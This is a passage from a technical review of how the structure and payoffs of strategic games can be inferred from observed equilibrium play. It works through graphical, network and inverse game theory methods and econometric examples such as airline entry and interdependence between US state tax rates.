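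The positive-payoff requirement excludes the chain and the star, where player 1's payoff is always zero, but it still doesn't settle the graph. In a directed cycle, player 2 copies player 1, player 3 copies player 2 and player 1 copies player 3. With weights of 1, everyone's payoff is 1 when all three agree, and the only equilibria are again everyone at +1 and everyone at −1. The complete graph and the reversed cycle have the same equilibria and also meet the requirement. Preferring sparser graphs favours the two cycles over the complete graph but doesn't distinguish between them. The experiment on players 1 and 2 does, because player 3 copies player 2 in one cycle and player 1 in the other.

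### More than two actions

Players in a polymatrix game can have more than two actions. *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* proves that if each player has at most m actions, on the order of m⁴k⁴ log(nk) joint actions are enough to learn a game whose equilibria are approximately right, meaning that no player could gain more than some amount ε in the true game by switching away from one of them. Exact recovery requires at least on the order of k log(nm) observations.

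Even with unlimited data, ε would not reach zero, because logistic regression assumes a different distribution from the one that generates the data. Recovering the equilibria exactly also requires assuming that players in the true game lose more than ε by leaving an equilibrium. Even then, the graph remains unidentifiable, and the guarantee does not cover it.

This limits what we can conclude from the results on real votes. The graph learned from United Nations General Assembly votes put Arab League countries in one connected group and Southeast Asian countries in another. Countries in the same group vote almost identically, so the groups summarize the votes reasonably well, but the arrows within a group are not good evidence of which countries lead.

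The same paper reports a price of anarchy, the ratio of the best total payoff the players could reach together to their total payoff in equilibrium, of 3.0 for the UN and 2.6 for Congress. Equilibria alone can't determine this ratio, because giving one country a bonus that depends only on how the others vote changes the totals but leaves every best response the same.

### Continuous actions

The data are richer when players choose quantities instead of yes or no. *Provable Computational and Statistical Guarantees for Efficient Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games* (Barik and Honorio, 2019) studies games in which each player wants its action to be as close as possible to a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. An action can be a list of numbers, such as a company's spending on each of several advertising auctions. The analyst sees equilibria with independent noise added to each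 player's action and regresses each player's action on everyone else's.

Under an incoherence condition, on the order of c⁵k³ log(kcn) observations are enough to recover the approximate equilibria. If the true weights are also large enough, the method recovers the exact graph, which is a stronger guarantee than Ghoshal and Honorio could give for two actions.

The requirement on the weights matters because the earlier ambiguity also arises here. Suppose three players each choose a number. In one game each copies the next player around a circle, and in another each matches the average of the other two. Both games have the same equilibria, the joint actions in which all three numbers are equal, and adding independent noise does not make the games distinguishable. This does not contradict the theorem, because neither game meets its minimum weight. That minimum rises with the noise and with how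 closely the players' actions move together.

*Provable Sample Complexity Guarantees for Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games* (Barik and Honorio, 2020) drops the assumption about the form of the payoffs, but requires the analyst to see a noisy payoff for every player along with each joint action. Its example is a market in which the analyst sees both the quantities producers choose and their revenue. If each payoff is a sum of unknown functions of pairs of actions, on the order of k³ log n observations are enough to recover the graph and approximate the payoffs.

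Seeing payoffs helps only if the actions vary enough. In Honorio and Ortiz's chain and star, player 3's payoff is 1 in both equilibria of both games, so an analyst who saw only unanimous play could not tell whom player 3 follows. Barik and Honorio's conditions exclude such cases, again by limiting how closely non-neighbours' actions can track neighbours' actions.

### Potential and aggregative games

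A potential game has a single function of the joint action that captures every player's incentive to switch, and its equilibria are the joint actions where no player can raise that function by switching alone. *Learning Tree Structured Potential Games* (Garg and Jaakkola, 2016) also assumes that the graph is a tree. Even then, the paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any tree fits a set of observed equilibria by a required margin, so it uses an approximate algorithm and gives no guarantee on the number of observations needed.

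Assuming that the graph is a tree would not by itself resolve the ambiguity either. Three players in a line who want to match their neighbours have the same two equilibria whichever of them is in the middle. Garg and Jaakkola's data also include a known context for each observation, which shifts each player's own preferences. When the context pushes player 1 strongly towards yes and player 2 strongly towards no, player 3's choice can show which of them player 3 follows, much as in the experiment.

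They tested this on a simulated chain of six players with random contexts. From 100 outcomes, they kept the 78 in which every player preferred its action by a clear margin, and the algorithm recovered the chain exactly. There are 1,296 possible trees on six players, so the algorithm is very unlikely to have found the right one by chance. However, this was a single small game, and the algorithm was given in advance the fact that the graph was a tree.

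Potential games on a tree can't represent one-way influence. *Local Aggregative Games* (Garg and Jaakkola, 2017) therefore allows any connected directed graph and lets a player's payoff depend on its own action and a summary of its neighbours' actions, such as the share who vote yes. In one extension, the payoff also depends on the actions of more distant players, with less weight the farther away they are.

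Their main result on learning the graph is that an algorithm that can only query the objective value of one candidate graph at a time may need exponentially many queries to find a graph close to the minimum. They argue that data on several distinct equilibria could avoid this by ruling out most candidates. That is plausible for finding some graph that fits the data, but several equilibria do not always identify the true graph, since different graphs can share them, as the chain and the star share two.

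### Linear-quadratic network games

Economists often use a game in which player i chooses a number xᵢ, such as hours of effort, and receives

uᵢ = bᵢxᵢ − ½xᵢ² + β xᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ.

Here bᵢ is player i's own benefit from acting, gᵢⱼ is the strength of i's link to j, and β sets how much links matter overall. The best response is xᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼxⱼ. Stacking these equations gives the equilibrium x = (I − βG)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix and G holds the links. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that a player's equilibrium action therefore depends on its position in the whole network, not just on its direct links.

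Leng, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks*, infer the links and the benefits together from several games played on the same network, with β given. The actions alone don't determine the graph, because for any graph, setting b = x − βGx reproduces them exactly. Selecting a graph therefore requires an assumption about the benefits. The basic version of the method assumes they are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

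A two-player example shows why assumptions about the benefits matter. If the benefits are independent and each player raises its action by 0.5 for every unit of the other's, their actions have a correlation of 0.8. If neither influences the other but their benefits have a correlation of 0.8, the actions look exactly the same. Friends with similar tastes would produce this pattern without influencing each other. Leng and her co-authors also consider dependent benefits, but their answer still relies on an assumption about how benefits relate to the network.

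Enough games determine the graph if the players' benefits are independent with equal variance, and links are equally strong in both directions but not so strong that play becomes unstable. One-way links are harder to identify because there are more possible links than variances and covariances to estimate them from. With ten players and normally distributed actions, there are 90 possible directed links but only 55 variances and covariances, so the analyst would also need sparsity or some other restriction.

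*Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games* (2022) presents a method that learns to map equilibrium actions to networks without being given the form of the payoffs. It covers linear-quadratic games, a variant of linear influence games, and Barik and Honorio's continuous games. No such mapping can distinguish two networks that produce the same actions, so in those cases the method's answer has to depend on what it has learned about which networks are common.

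*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) chooses the game that least violates the equilibrium conditions on the observed data, then uses that game to plan interventions. A close fit supports this use if the interventions resemble conditions already in the data. It is weaker support for a new kind of intervention, because the chain and the star fit unanimous play equally well but give different predictions of what player 3 will do.

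*Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing* (2026) points out a related problem with repeatedly observing the same linear-quadratic game. Once play settles, each round repeats the last and adds almost no information about the links. The paper proposes intervening in the game. For example, an electricity company could offer temporary rebates to selected households and track how the changes spread to others.

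## Inferring payoffs from equilibrium play

An analyst who knows the graph may still not know what the players want. Inverse game theory is the problem of finding which payoffs would make the observed play an equilibrium, given the players, their actions and usually the graph. Economists studied a similar problem much earlier for a single shopper, where each purchase at a given set of prices rules out some preferences.

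As with linear influence games, payoffs that are all zero fit any play, because nobody can gain by switching. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) point out in *Inverse Game Theory* that multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged. More data cannot remove either problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a kicker and a goalkeeper face each other in many penalty kicks, and each picks a side without seeing the other's choice. The kicker shoots to the goalkeeper's left 60% of the time, and the goalkeeper dives left half the time. If this is a Nash equilibrium, the goalkeeper must be indifferent between diving left and diving right, since otherwise the goalkeeper would always choose the better one.

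Let a and b be the goalkeeper's payoffs for diving left when the kick goes left and right, and let c and d be the payoffs for diving right in the same two cases. Indifference requires

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6c + 0.4d, or 0.6(a − c) = 0.4(d − b).

Unless both differences are zero, the ratio of a − c to d − b is 2 to 3. Guessing correctly therefore matters less to the goalkeeper on a left kick than on a right kick. Right kicks are rarer, so the goalkeeper would always dive left if guessing correctly mattered equally on both.

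Many different sets of four payoffs satisfy this single equation. It still holds if we add any amount to both payoffs for left kicks and any other amount to both payoffs for right kicks. It also holds if we multiply all four payoffs by any number, even a negative one, which would describe a goalkeeper who prefers to dive the wrong way.

The goalkeeper's own frequencies do not appear in the equation. Under exact equilibrium, each player's choices constrain the other player's payoffs.

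The choice among payoffs that fit the data matters when conditions change. Suppose the goalkeeper's payoff for diving left on a left kick rises by 1. The table shows five sets of payoffs that fit the original data equally well and, for each set, the share of left kicks that would keep the goalkeeper indifferent after the increase.

| a (left dive, left kick) | b (left dive, right kick) | c (right dive, left kick) | d (right dive, right kick) | Left kicks after the bonus |
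|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| 12 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 59% |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows differ only in the added amounts and give the same prediction. The scale and the sign change the prediction, so seeing how the kicker responds to a real bonus could help determine them. This is why some methods use data from several environments.

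### Reporting every compatible payoff

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) estimate the feasible payoff set instead of choosing among these answers. This set contains every pair of payoff tables that would make two players' observed policies an equilibrium. An analyst can narrow it later using other knowledge. For example, if the penalty kick is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the same four numbers have to make both players indifferent, which leaves only a constant and the scale undetermined.

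Their procedure counts how often each player chooses each action, treats these frequencies as the true policies, and returns all the payoffs that make these policies an equilibrium. Given the frequencies, linear inequalities describe the set of such payoffs.

It is harder to work out how many observations bring the estimated set close to the true one. Barbara and colleagues restrict payoffs to between −1 and 1. They count two sets as within ε of each other if, for every game in either set, the other contains a game whose corresponding payoffs all differ by at most about ε.

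Rare actions can abruptly change the set of compatible payoffs. Suppose the kicker always shoots left. If the goalkeeper always dives left too, the compatible payoffs only have to make diving left at least as good as diving right. If the goalkeeper dives right once in a million kicks, an exact equilibrium requires the two dives to be equally good. A payoff of 1 for diving left and −1 for diving right is compatible with the first policy, but is at a distance of 1 from the nearest payoffs compatible with the second. A few thousand kicks would almost never distinguish the two policies. Since the goalkeeper could dive right even less often, no fixed number of observations is enough for every game.

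Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that each player chooses every action either never or with at least some minimum probability p. The number of observations needed is then on the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of actions per player and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, and that their procedure matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

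The first term covers the observations needed to find out which actions the players ever use. An action played 1% of the time takes about 300 observations to appear at least once with 95% probability. The second term covers the observations needed to estimate the frequencies of those actions, and halving ε quadruples it.

The problem is milder if the players are only approximately in equilibrium, so that each could gain up to α by changing strategy. A goalkeeper who dives right 5% of the time could lose up to α/0.05 on each of those dives. With α = 0.2 this limit is 4, but payoffs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the right dives no longer rule out any payoffs that make diving left better.

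For small ε, the requirement becomes (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), so dividing α by ten multiplies the data needed by ten. The analyst also has to supply α, because the procedure does not estimate it. A higher value makes the set easier to estimate, but also larger and so less informative.

All these rates describe how accurately one can estimate the set. With unlimited data, the set would be no smaller and would still include the game in which every payoff is zero.

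### Choosing one answer from the set

Choosing a single estimate from the set of payoffs compatible with the observed behaviour requires an additional rule. In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui and colleagues (2025) choose the incenter, roughly the point farthest from the set's boundaries, and argue that it is the choice most robust to the observed behaviour. This is a sensible way to protect an estimate against small errors, but it gives no reason to think the players' real payoffs are near the centre.

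An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to choose payoffs. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) choose a prediction directly, using correlated equilibrium, a broader concept than Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by being the only one to depart from the recommendations. The players' actions can therefore depend on each other, whereas in a Nash equilibrium players randomise independently.

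The method assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, with unknown weights. For a driver, the features might be travel time and fuel use. The method then uses regret, which is the most that any player could gain on average by following a rule such as "whenever the signal recommends the highway, take the side road instead".

Because the true weights are unknown, Waugh and colleagues require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights. If a prediction broke this rule for some weights, players with those weights would have more reason to deviate from the prediction than from what they actually did.

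Waugh and colleagues prove that this infinite set of conditions is equivalent to finitely many linear constraints. Each possible deviation has a list of how much it would change each feature on average. The constraints require each deviation's list under the predicted behaviour to be a weighted average of the lists under the observed behaviour.

Many predictions usually satisfy these constraints, so the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. Of these predictions, it has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a score that penalises giving low probability to what happens. The calculation also produces payoff weights that are useful for prediction, but many other weights could fit the same behaviour.

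Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes, giving 16,384 joint actions. The drivers cared mostly about travel time and slightly about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Directly estimating the probability of each joint action gave better predictions, but only after about 10,000 observations.

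They also used what the method had learned to predict behaviour in four modified games. They compared its predictions with those of a logistic model based on the outcomes' features, because some of the new games had different joint actions and so could not be predicted by counting joint actions. Lower scores are better, and the true distribution would score about 2.7.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Maximum-entropy method |
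|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| An extra driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| A fuel shortage | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The results show that using incentives helps in generalising from a small sample. However, the simulated drivers were close to a correlated equilibrium, and the analyst knew which features mattered to them. The test does not show how well the method would work with real drivers who cared about a feature the analyst had left out.

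### Assuming a form for the payoffs

Larger games need a more compact description of payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers study games in which each player's payoff is a sum of values attached to a manageable number of outcomes. In a graphical game, each outcome is a combination of actions by a player and its neighbours. In a congestion game, an outcome might be "five drivers on this road", and its value reflects the delay.

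Every equilibrium condition is then a linear inequality in the unknown values. The probabilities in these inequalities are sums over an enormous number of joint actions, but Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to calculate them without listing them all. A linear program can then find values that satisfy the inequalities in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. This works for graphical, polymatrix, congestion and scheduling games, among others.

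Finding payoffs that explain a given equilibrium can be easier than finding an equilibrium from given payoffs, because the first only requires solving a linear program, while computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even for two players.

The program still needs a way to exclude trivial answers. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's values to add up to 1, which excludes all zeros but still allows constant payoffs in a graphical game. They suggest avoiding constant payoffs by choosing the non-negative values with maximum entropy. As written, this would favour constant payoffs, because entropy is highest when all the values are equal. To ensure that a player prefers some outcomes to others, the program would need a different rule, such as a minimum gap between some payoffs.

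The problem becomes much harder if the graph is unknown. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider several games in which the players and their payoff values stay the same but the graph may change. They prove that it is NP-hard to choose each game's graph from a few candidates and find payoffs that explain all the observed equilibria, provided that no player is always indifferent.

Their proof encodes a standard hard problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the encoding, each variable is a player and each clause is a game. The three candidate graphs for a game each connect a dummy player to one of the three players in the clause, so choosing a graph means choosing which part of the clause to make true. A player cannot prefer "true" in one game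 and "false" in another, because its payoffs are the same in both. A consistent choice of graphs would therefore solve the 3-SAT problem.

This is a worst-case result about exact answers, so approximate methods may still work well on typical data. But it shows that knowing the graph can make a large difference even when the number of observations stays the same.

A linear program also stops working if payoffs depend on the unknown parameters in a more complicated way. Inverse multiagent learning, which infers payoffs from samples of several players' behaviour, can instead treat the problem as a min-max optimisation:

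min over θ of max over y of Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ)].

Here x is the observed play, θ is a candidate set of payoff parameters and yᵢ is an alternative policy for player i. The inner search finds the most each player could gain if only that player switched policy, and adds up these gains. The outer search adjusts θ to minimize their total, which is zero exactly when the observed play is an equilibrium under θ.

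For example, suppose the goalkeeper's payoff is 1 for any correct guess and 0 otherwise. Always diving left would earn 0.6 on average, while the observed policy earns 0.5, so the goalkeeper could gain 0.1 by switching. Raising the payoff for guessing a right kick to 1.5 removes this gain, because both dives then earn 0.6. Setting both payoffs to zero would also remove it, so this approach still depends on a family of payoffs that excludes trivial answers.

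The search does not require a list of every compatible game, which makes it attractive for large games. But it returns only one compatible game and does not show how different the others are. Barbara and colleagues also note that previous work on recovering a single pair of payoff parameters and equilibrium relied on querying payoffs during the search.

### Learning from imperfect choices

In an exact Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses has the same expected payoff, so how often the player chooses each action does not show how strong its preferences are. The frequencies can reveal preference strength if players sometimes make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

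In the usual form of a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's expected payoff), given the other players' policies. A higher λ means players respond more sharply to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose uniformly at random, and as λ grows their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu et al., 2025) uses this model to infer payoffs in two-player zero-sum games. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities turns the equilibrium conditions into linear equations, because the log ratio of two actions' probabilities equals λ times the difference in their expected payoffs.

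Suppose the penalty kick is zero-sum, and the goalkeeper gets L for guessing a left kick correctly, R for guessing a right kick correctly and 0 for a wrong guess. The goalkeeper dives each way equally often, and the kicker favours the left by 60 to 40, so

0.6L − 0.4R = (1/λ) log(0.5/0.5) = 0

0.5R − 0.5L = (1/λ) log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405/λ.

If λ = 1, the only solution is L ≈ 1.62 and R ≈ 2.43. The ratio is still 2 to 3, but the model now determines the scale and sign too. An exact Nash equilibrium could explain the same frequencies only if L and R were both zero, since otherwise the goalkeeper and the kicker would have to go left equally often. The extra information comes from treating the kicker's preference for the left as a response to payoffs, whereas the Nash model treats the kicker as indifferent.

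A game with m actions for one player and n for the other gives m + n − 2 such equations. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations but 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that payoffs are weighted sums of d known features. They prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when d of the equations are independent, which they express as a rank condition on the coefficient matrix.

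Whether the rank condition holds depends on how the players behave. In the penalty kick, the two equations are independent as long as the players go left at different rates. If both go left exactly half the time, both equations reduce to L = R, and any common value fits, no matter how many kicks are observed and even if λ is known.

When the condition holds, Liao and colleagues estimate the frequencies and then find the weights by least squares. The total squared error in the payoff table falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. When the condition fails, they return a set that, with high probability, contains all compatible weights. This set approaches the true set at a rate of 1/√N if the analyst can bound the size of the weights.

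Rare actions are also a problem here, because the method uses logarithms. Overestimating a probability of 0.1% as 0.2% changes its logarithm as much as overestimating 40% as 80%. An action that never appears in the data has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. The guarantees for least squares therefore require the error in the frequencies to be smaller than the probability of the rarest action.

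Liao and colleagues also extend the method to games that move through a series of states, where the analyst has to estimate how actions change the state. In both settings, the same choice frequencies would give different payoffs under a different assumption about how players' mistakes depend on payoffs. Apparent mistakes could also come from players who reason only a step or two ahead.

### When the players' rationality is unknown

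Liao and colleagues assume that λ is known, but it rarely is. In the penalty kick, changing λ from 1 to 2 halves the inferred payoffs to about 0.81 and 1.22 without changing the predicted frequencies, so we can't use the frequencies alone to distinguish a careful player with little at stake from an erratic player with a lot at stake.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) address this trade-off in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. They describe rationality by a temperature τ = 1/λ, so a higher temperature means more random play. If payoff weights θ and temperature τ fit the data, then kθ and kτ fit equally well for any positive k, so the frequencies can determine only the ratio θ/τ.

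To separate the weights θ from the temperature τ, Virk and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They first estimate θ/τ by least squares. Dividing the known norm by the norm of this estimate gives the temperature, and multiplying the estimate by the temperature gives the weights.

In the penalty kick, the estimated ratio of payoffs to temperature is (1.62, 2.43), which has a norm of about 2.92. If the true payoffs have a norm of 1, the temperature is 0.34 and the payoffs are 0.55 and 0.83. If they have a norm of 5, the temperature is 1.71 and the payoffs are 2.77 and 4.16. Both sets of values fit the observed kicks equally well.

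Virk and colleagues prove that, when the norm of the weights is known, the weights and the temperature are both identifiable if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose uniformly at random. They also show that assuming the wrong norm changes the scale of the estimated weights but not their direction. In simulations, they varied the assumed norm from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated temperature changed in proportion, while the error in the weights' direction stayed low.

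The direction is enough to compare the importance of different features. Predicting play in a new game with the same features doesn't require separating θ from τ either, as long as the players' temperature stays the same. The scale matters for predicting the effect of a payment of known size, such as the goalkeeper's bonus.

Virk and colleagues also compared their method with one that assumes a temperature. They simulated games with ten actions per player, five features, a weight norm of 1 and a true temperature of 2, and used 10,000 observations from each.

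| Method | Assumed temperature | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind method, given the norm | None | 0.124 |
| Standard method | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Standard method | 1 | 0.503 |
| Standard method | 4 | 1.045 |

They conclude that the blind method performs about as well as one that knows the temperature, but the blind method was given the correct norm, which is just as informative about the scale. The large errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale. When the norm is 1, assuming half the true temperature halves the weights, which alone gives an error of 0.5, and assuming double the true temperature doubles them, which alone gives an error of 1. The method is therefore most useful to an analyst who has a better idea of the size of the payoffs than of how consistently the players pursue them.

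## Using changes in conditions to identify influence and payoffs

Behaviour under a single set of conditions is usually compatible with many games. Economists therefore look for a change in conditions that came from outside the game, such as a rise in one firm's costs, and study how each player responded. They did not arrange the change, so they have to argue that it affected behaviour only in the ways their model allows.

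### The reflection problem

Students at the same high school may make similar decisions about dropping out because they influence each other, because they share the same teachers and job market, or because families in similar circumstances live near the same school. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) asks when data on behaviour can separate these explanations. An endogenous effect is a student's response to what other students do, while an exogenous effect is a response to what those students are like, such as how poor their families are.

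Suppose a student's risk of dropping out, in percentage points, rises by 1 for each point of the student's own hardship. In an endogenous model, it also rises by 0.5 for each percentage point of the school's dropout rate. In an exogenous model, it also rises by 1 for each point of the school's average hardship, but doesn't depend on the dropout rate. A school with an average hardship of 10 has a dropout rate of 20% in both models, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 and 10 + 10 both equal 20. In both models, every student's risk equals the student's own hardship plus the school's average, so data on hardship and dropping out cannot distinguish the models.

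The difference would matter to a school considering a counselling programme. If counselling directly lowers every student's risk by 1 point, the dropout rate falls by 1 point in the exogenous model but by 2 in the endogenous one, because each student who stays makes others more likely to stay.

Manski calls this the reflection problem, because a group's average behaviour reflects the behaviour of its members. The problem gets worse if the analyst doesn't know each person's reference group, meaning the group whose behaviour might influence them. Suppose the data contain students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. An analyst who assumes that each student's reference group is students of the same ability and ethnicity will find the data consistent with students matching their group's average, with no direct effect of ability. Another analyst might assume that the reference group is everyone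 of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity also affect achievement directly. The same data would then be consistent with no influence between students.

Knowing the groups helps identify influence only if characteristics vary within groups and average characteristics vary between them. Even in Manski's linear model with no exogenous effects and no unobserved conditions that members share, the strength of influence can't be identified if everyone in a group has the same characteristics, because the analyst can't separate a person's own characteristics from the group's average. It also can't be identified if every group has the same average characteristics, because average behaviour is then the same in every group and the analyst has no differences to compare.

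### Shifting one firm's profit but not its rival's

The same difficulty arises when firms decide whether to enter a market. Two airlines may often fly the same routes because they hardly hurt each other's profits, or because those routes are attractive for reasons missing from the data. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, describe a two-firm game in which firm 1's profit from entering is

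α₁X₁ + δ₂y₂ + ε₁.

X₁ is the observed conditions, y₂ is 1 if firm 2 enters and 0 if it doesn't, and ε₁ is a part of profit that both firms know but the analyst does not. Firm 2's profit has the same form. The competitive effect δ₂ is negative if firm 2's entry hurts firm 1. Each firm enters if it would at least break even, given what the other does.

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable directly affects one firm's profit but not the other's. Suppose a cost rises for firm 1 alone, and firm 2 then enters more often. Under the exclusion restriction, firm 2 can only be responding to firm 1's absence. If the cost is so high that firm 1 certainly stays out, firm 2 faces no rival, and the analyst can infer from its decisions how profitable it expects to be alone. The analyst can then work out the competitive effects from how often both firms enter.

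Ciliberto and Tamer prove that this identifies all the coefficients, up to scale, if each firm has such a variable and the variable can take any value. They also assume that the unobserved parts of profit are independent of the observed conditions. Few markets are extreme enough to rule out a firm's entry, so the most informative observations may be rare even where the theorem applies.

Entry games also tend to have more than one equilibrium. If each firm would earn 2 alone but lose 1 if both entered, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one with only firm 1 in the market and one with only firm 2. The payoffs do not determine which one occurs, so the analyst cannot predict from them alone how often firm 1 will be the only entrant.

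Bresnahan and Reiss (1990) avoided this problem by predicting only the number of firms, which is one in both equilibria. Their approach requires knowing that entry hurts rivals and, with more than two firms, that the firms are fairly alike. Otherwise, one equilibrium could have a single large firm and another could have two small ones. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2005) instead modelled how markets settle on an equilibrium. This gives a definite probability for each outcome, but the estimated payoffs depend on the selection model being right. Tamer (2003) showed that, in the two-firm game, an analyst with suitable excluded variables can identify the payoffs from how often both firms enter and how often neither does, because these two outcomes don't depend on how an equilibrium is selected if entry hurts rivals.

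Ciliberto and Tamer make no assumption about equilibrium selection, and usually obtain only bounds. Suppose that under some candidate payoffs, firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium in 30% of markets, and either firm could be the sole entrant in another 20%. Firm 1 should then be alone in 30% to 50% of markets. An observed share of 45% is compatible with these payoffs, but 60% would rule them out. The estimate is the set of all candidates that pass such tests, like the feasible payoff set for a two-player game. Excluded variables make this set smaller, because a candidate must satisfy the bounds at every observed value of those variables.

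They applied this to 2,742 US airline markets in 2001, each a pair of airports. Their excluded variables measured an airline's costs and its airport presence, which is based on the share of an airport's markets that the airline serves. The large airlines affected their rivals' profits differently than Southwest and the other low-cost airlines did, and airlines with more airport presence hurt their rivals more.

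This last finding means that an airline's airport presence also affects rivals, but only in markets the airline enters. Markets where it has too little presence to enter can therefore still show what a rival would earn without it. A more serious concern is that airlines may build up their presence at airports where they expect high profits for reasons missing from the data. Presence would then be correlated with the unobserved part of profit, and the comparison would mix up their effects.

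### Recovering a whole network

Outside changes can also help identify who influences whom. De Paula, Rasul and Souza (2023), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, use panel data, which follow the same players over many periods. Leaving out fixed differences between players and shocks that hit everyone equally, their model is

yᵢ = ρ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ + βxᵢ + γ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + εᵢ.

Here yᵢ is player i's action, xᵢ is an observed characteristic and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of j's influence on i. The endogenous effect is ρ and the exogenous effect is γ. The equation resembles the best response in a linear-quadratic network game, except that part of each player's benefit from acting depends on characteristics the analyst can see changing. When xⱼ changes, the effects spread through the network, and the analyst can measure how much every player's action responds.

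De Paula and his co-authors give an example with three players, here called A, B and C. The table shows how much each player's action changes when one player's characteristic rises by 1.

| | A's characteristic rises | B's characteristic rises | C's characteristic rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's action | 0.604 | 0.681 | 0 |
| B's action | 0.681 | 0.604 | 0 |
| C's action | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

C has no links to the others, so C's response to its own characteristic gives β = 0.4. A and B can only be linked to each other, and the analyst fixes the scale by setting the weight of this link to 1. When A's characteristic rises, A's action rises by 0.604 instead of 0.4. The extra 0.204 is A's response to B's action, which rises by 0.681, so ρ = 0.204/0.681 = 0.3. When B's characteristic rises, B's action rises by 0.604, which accounts for 0.3 × 0.604 = 0.181 of A's response. The remaining 0.5 is A's direct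 response to B's characteristic, so γ = 0.5.

The general theorem requires several conditions, but the network need not be sparse. Players must not influence themselves directly, and effects must fade as they spread. The endogenous and exogenous effects must not cancel out, so ρβ + γ must be nonzero. At least one player's incoming weights must add up to a known number. The network must stay the same throughout the data, although an extension allows it to change slowly. Players must also differ in how strongly their influence on others comes straight back to them. Under these conditions, at most two sets of parameters fit the responses, and only one does if ρ is positive and no weight is negative.

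An earlier version of the paper, by de Paula, Rasul and Souza (2019), shows that two networks with no links in common can otherwise produce exactly the same responses. In its example, five players stand in a circle. In the first network, each player gives equal weight to the two beside them, and in the second, each follows the other two. The second network needs ρ = 1.5, so the condition that effects fade would also rule it out.

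The analyst must also assume that the characteristics are unrelated to the unobserved causes of behaviour, or find another variable that is. Removing shocks common to everyone doesn't guarantee this. If a regional slump raised unemployment in two states and also changed their tax policies in ways the data didn't capture, one state could seem to be responding to the other.

State taxes are the paper's main application. The data cover the 48 mainland US states from 1962 to 2015, and the characteristics include income per person, unemployment and the shares of young and elderly people. Earlier research usually assumed that states compete with their geographic neighbours. De Paula and his co-authors instead estimated the network from the data, and found that a state raises its taxes by about 45 cents (standard error 13 cents) for each dollar increase in the weighted average of taxes in the states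 that influence it.

The 2019 version used the same states and years but found a very different network.

| | Geographic neighbours | 2019 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 214 | 144 | 49 |
| Links shared with geography | 214 | 79 | 9 |
| Links that run both ways | 100% | 29.2% | 12.2% |
| Delaware's influence | Its neighbours only | The most influential state | Influences no other state |

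The main theorem barely changed between the versions, so the differences must come mostly from how the authors estimated the network. These differences also affect the conclusions. In the 2019 version, the authors describe Delaware, a well-known tax haven, as especially important in driving other states' taxes. In the 2023 version, they find that tax havens have relatively little influence, and take this as a reason to worry less about states competing to cut taxes.

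The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the responses exactly. In practice, the analyst has to estimate 2,256 possible links among 48 states from 53 periods of data. The method therefore penalises links, which removes many weak ones. In a simulation based on friendships among 70 high-school students, with 100 periods of data, it recovered only 30% of the links. It also reported 113 strong links when there were 61, because each player's weights have to add up to 1 and the method assigns the weight of the missing links to the remaining ones.

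The method did better in another simulation, where the true network consisted of geographic neighbours. It found 89% of the strong links and 72% of the weak ones, and added no false links. Even so, the disagreement between the two versions suggests that the individual links in the tax network are much less certain than the existence of some influence between states, which both found.

### Changing the rules and changing the rival

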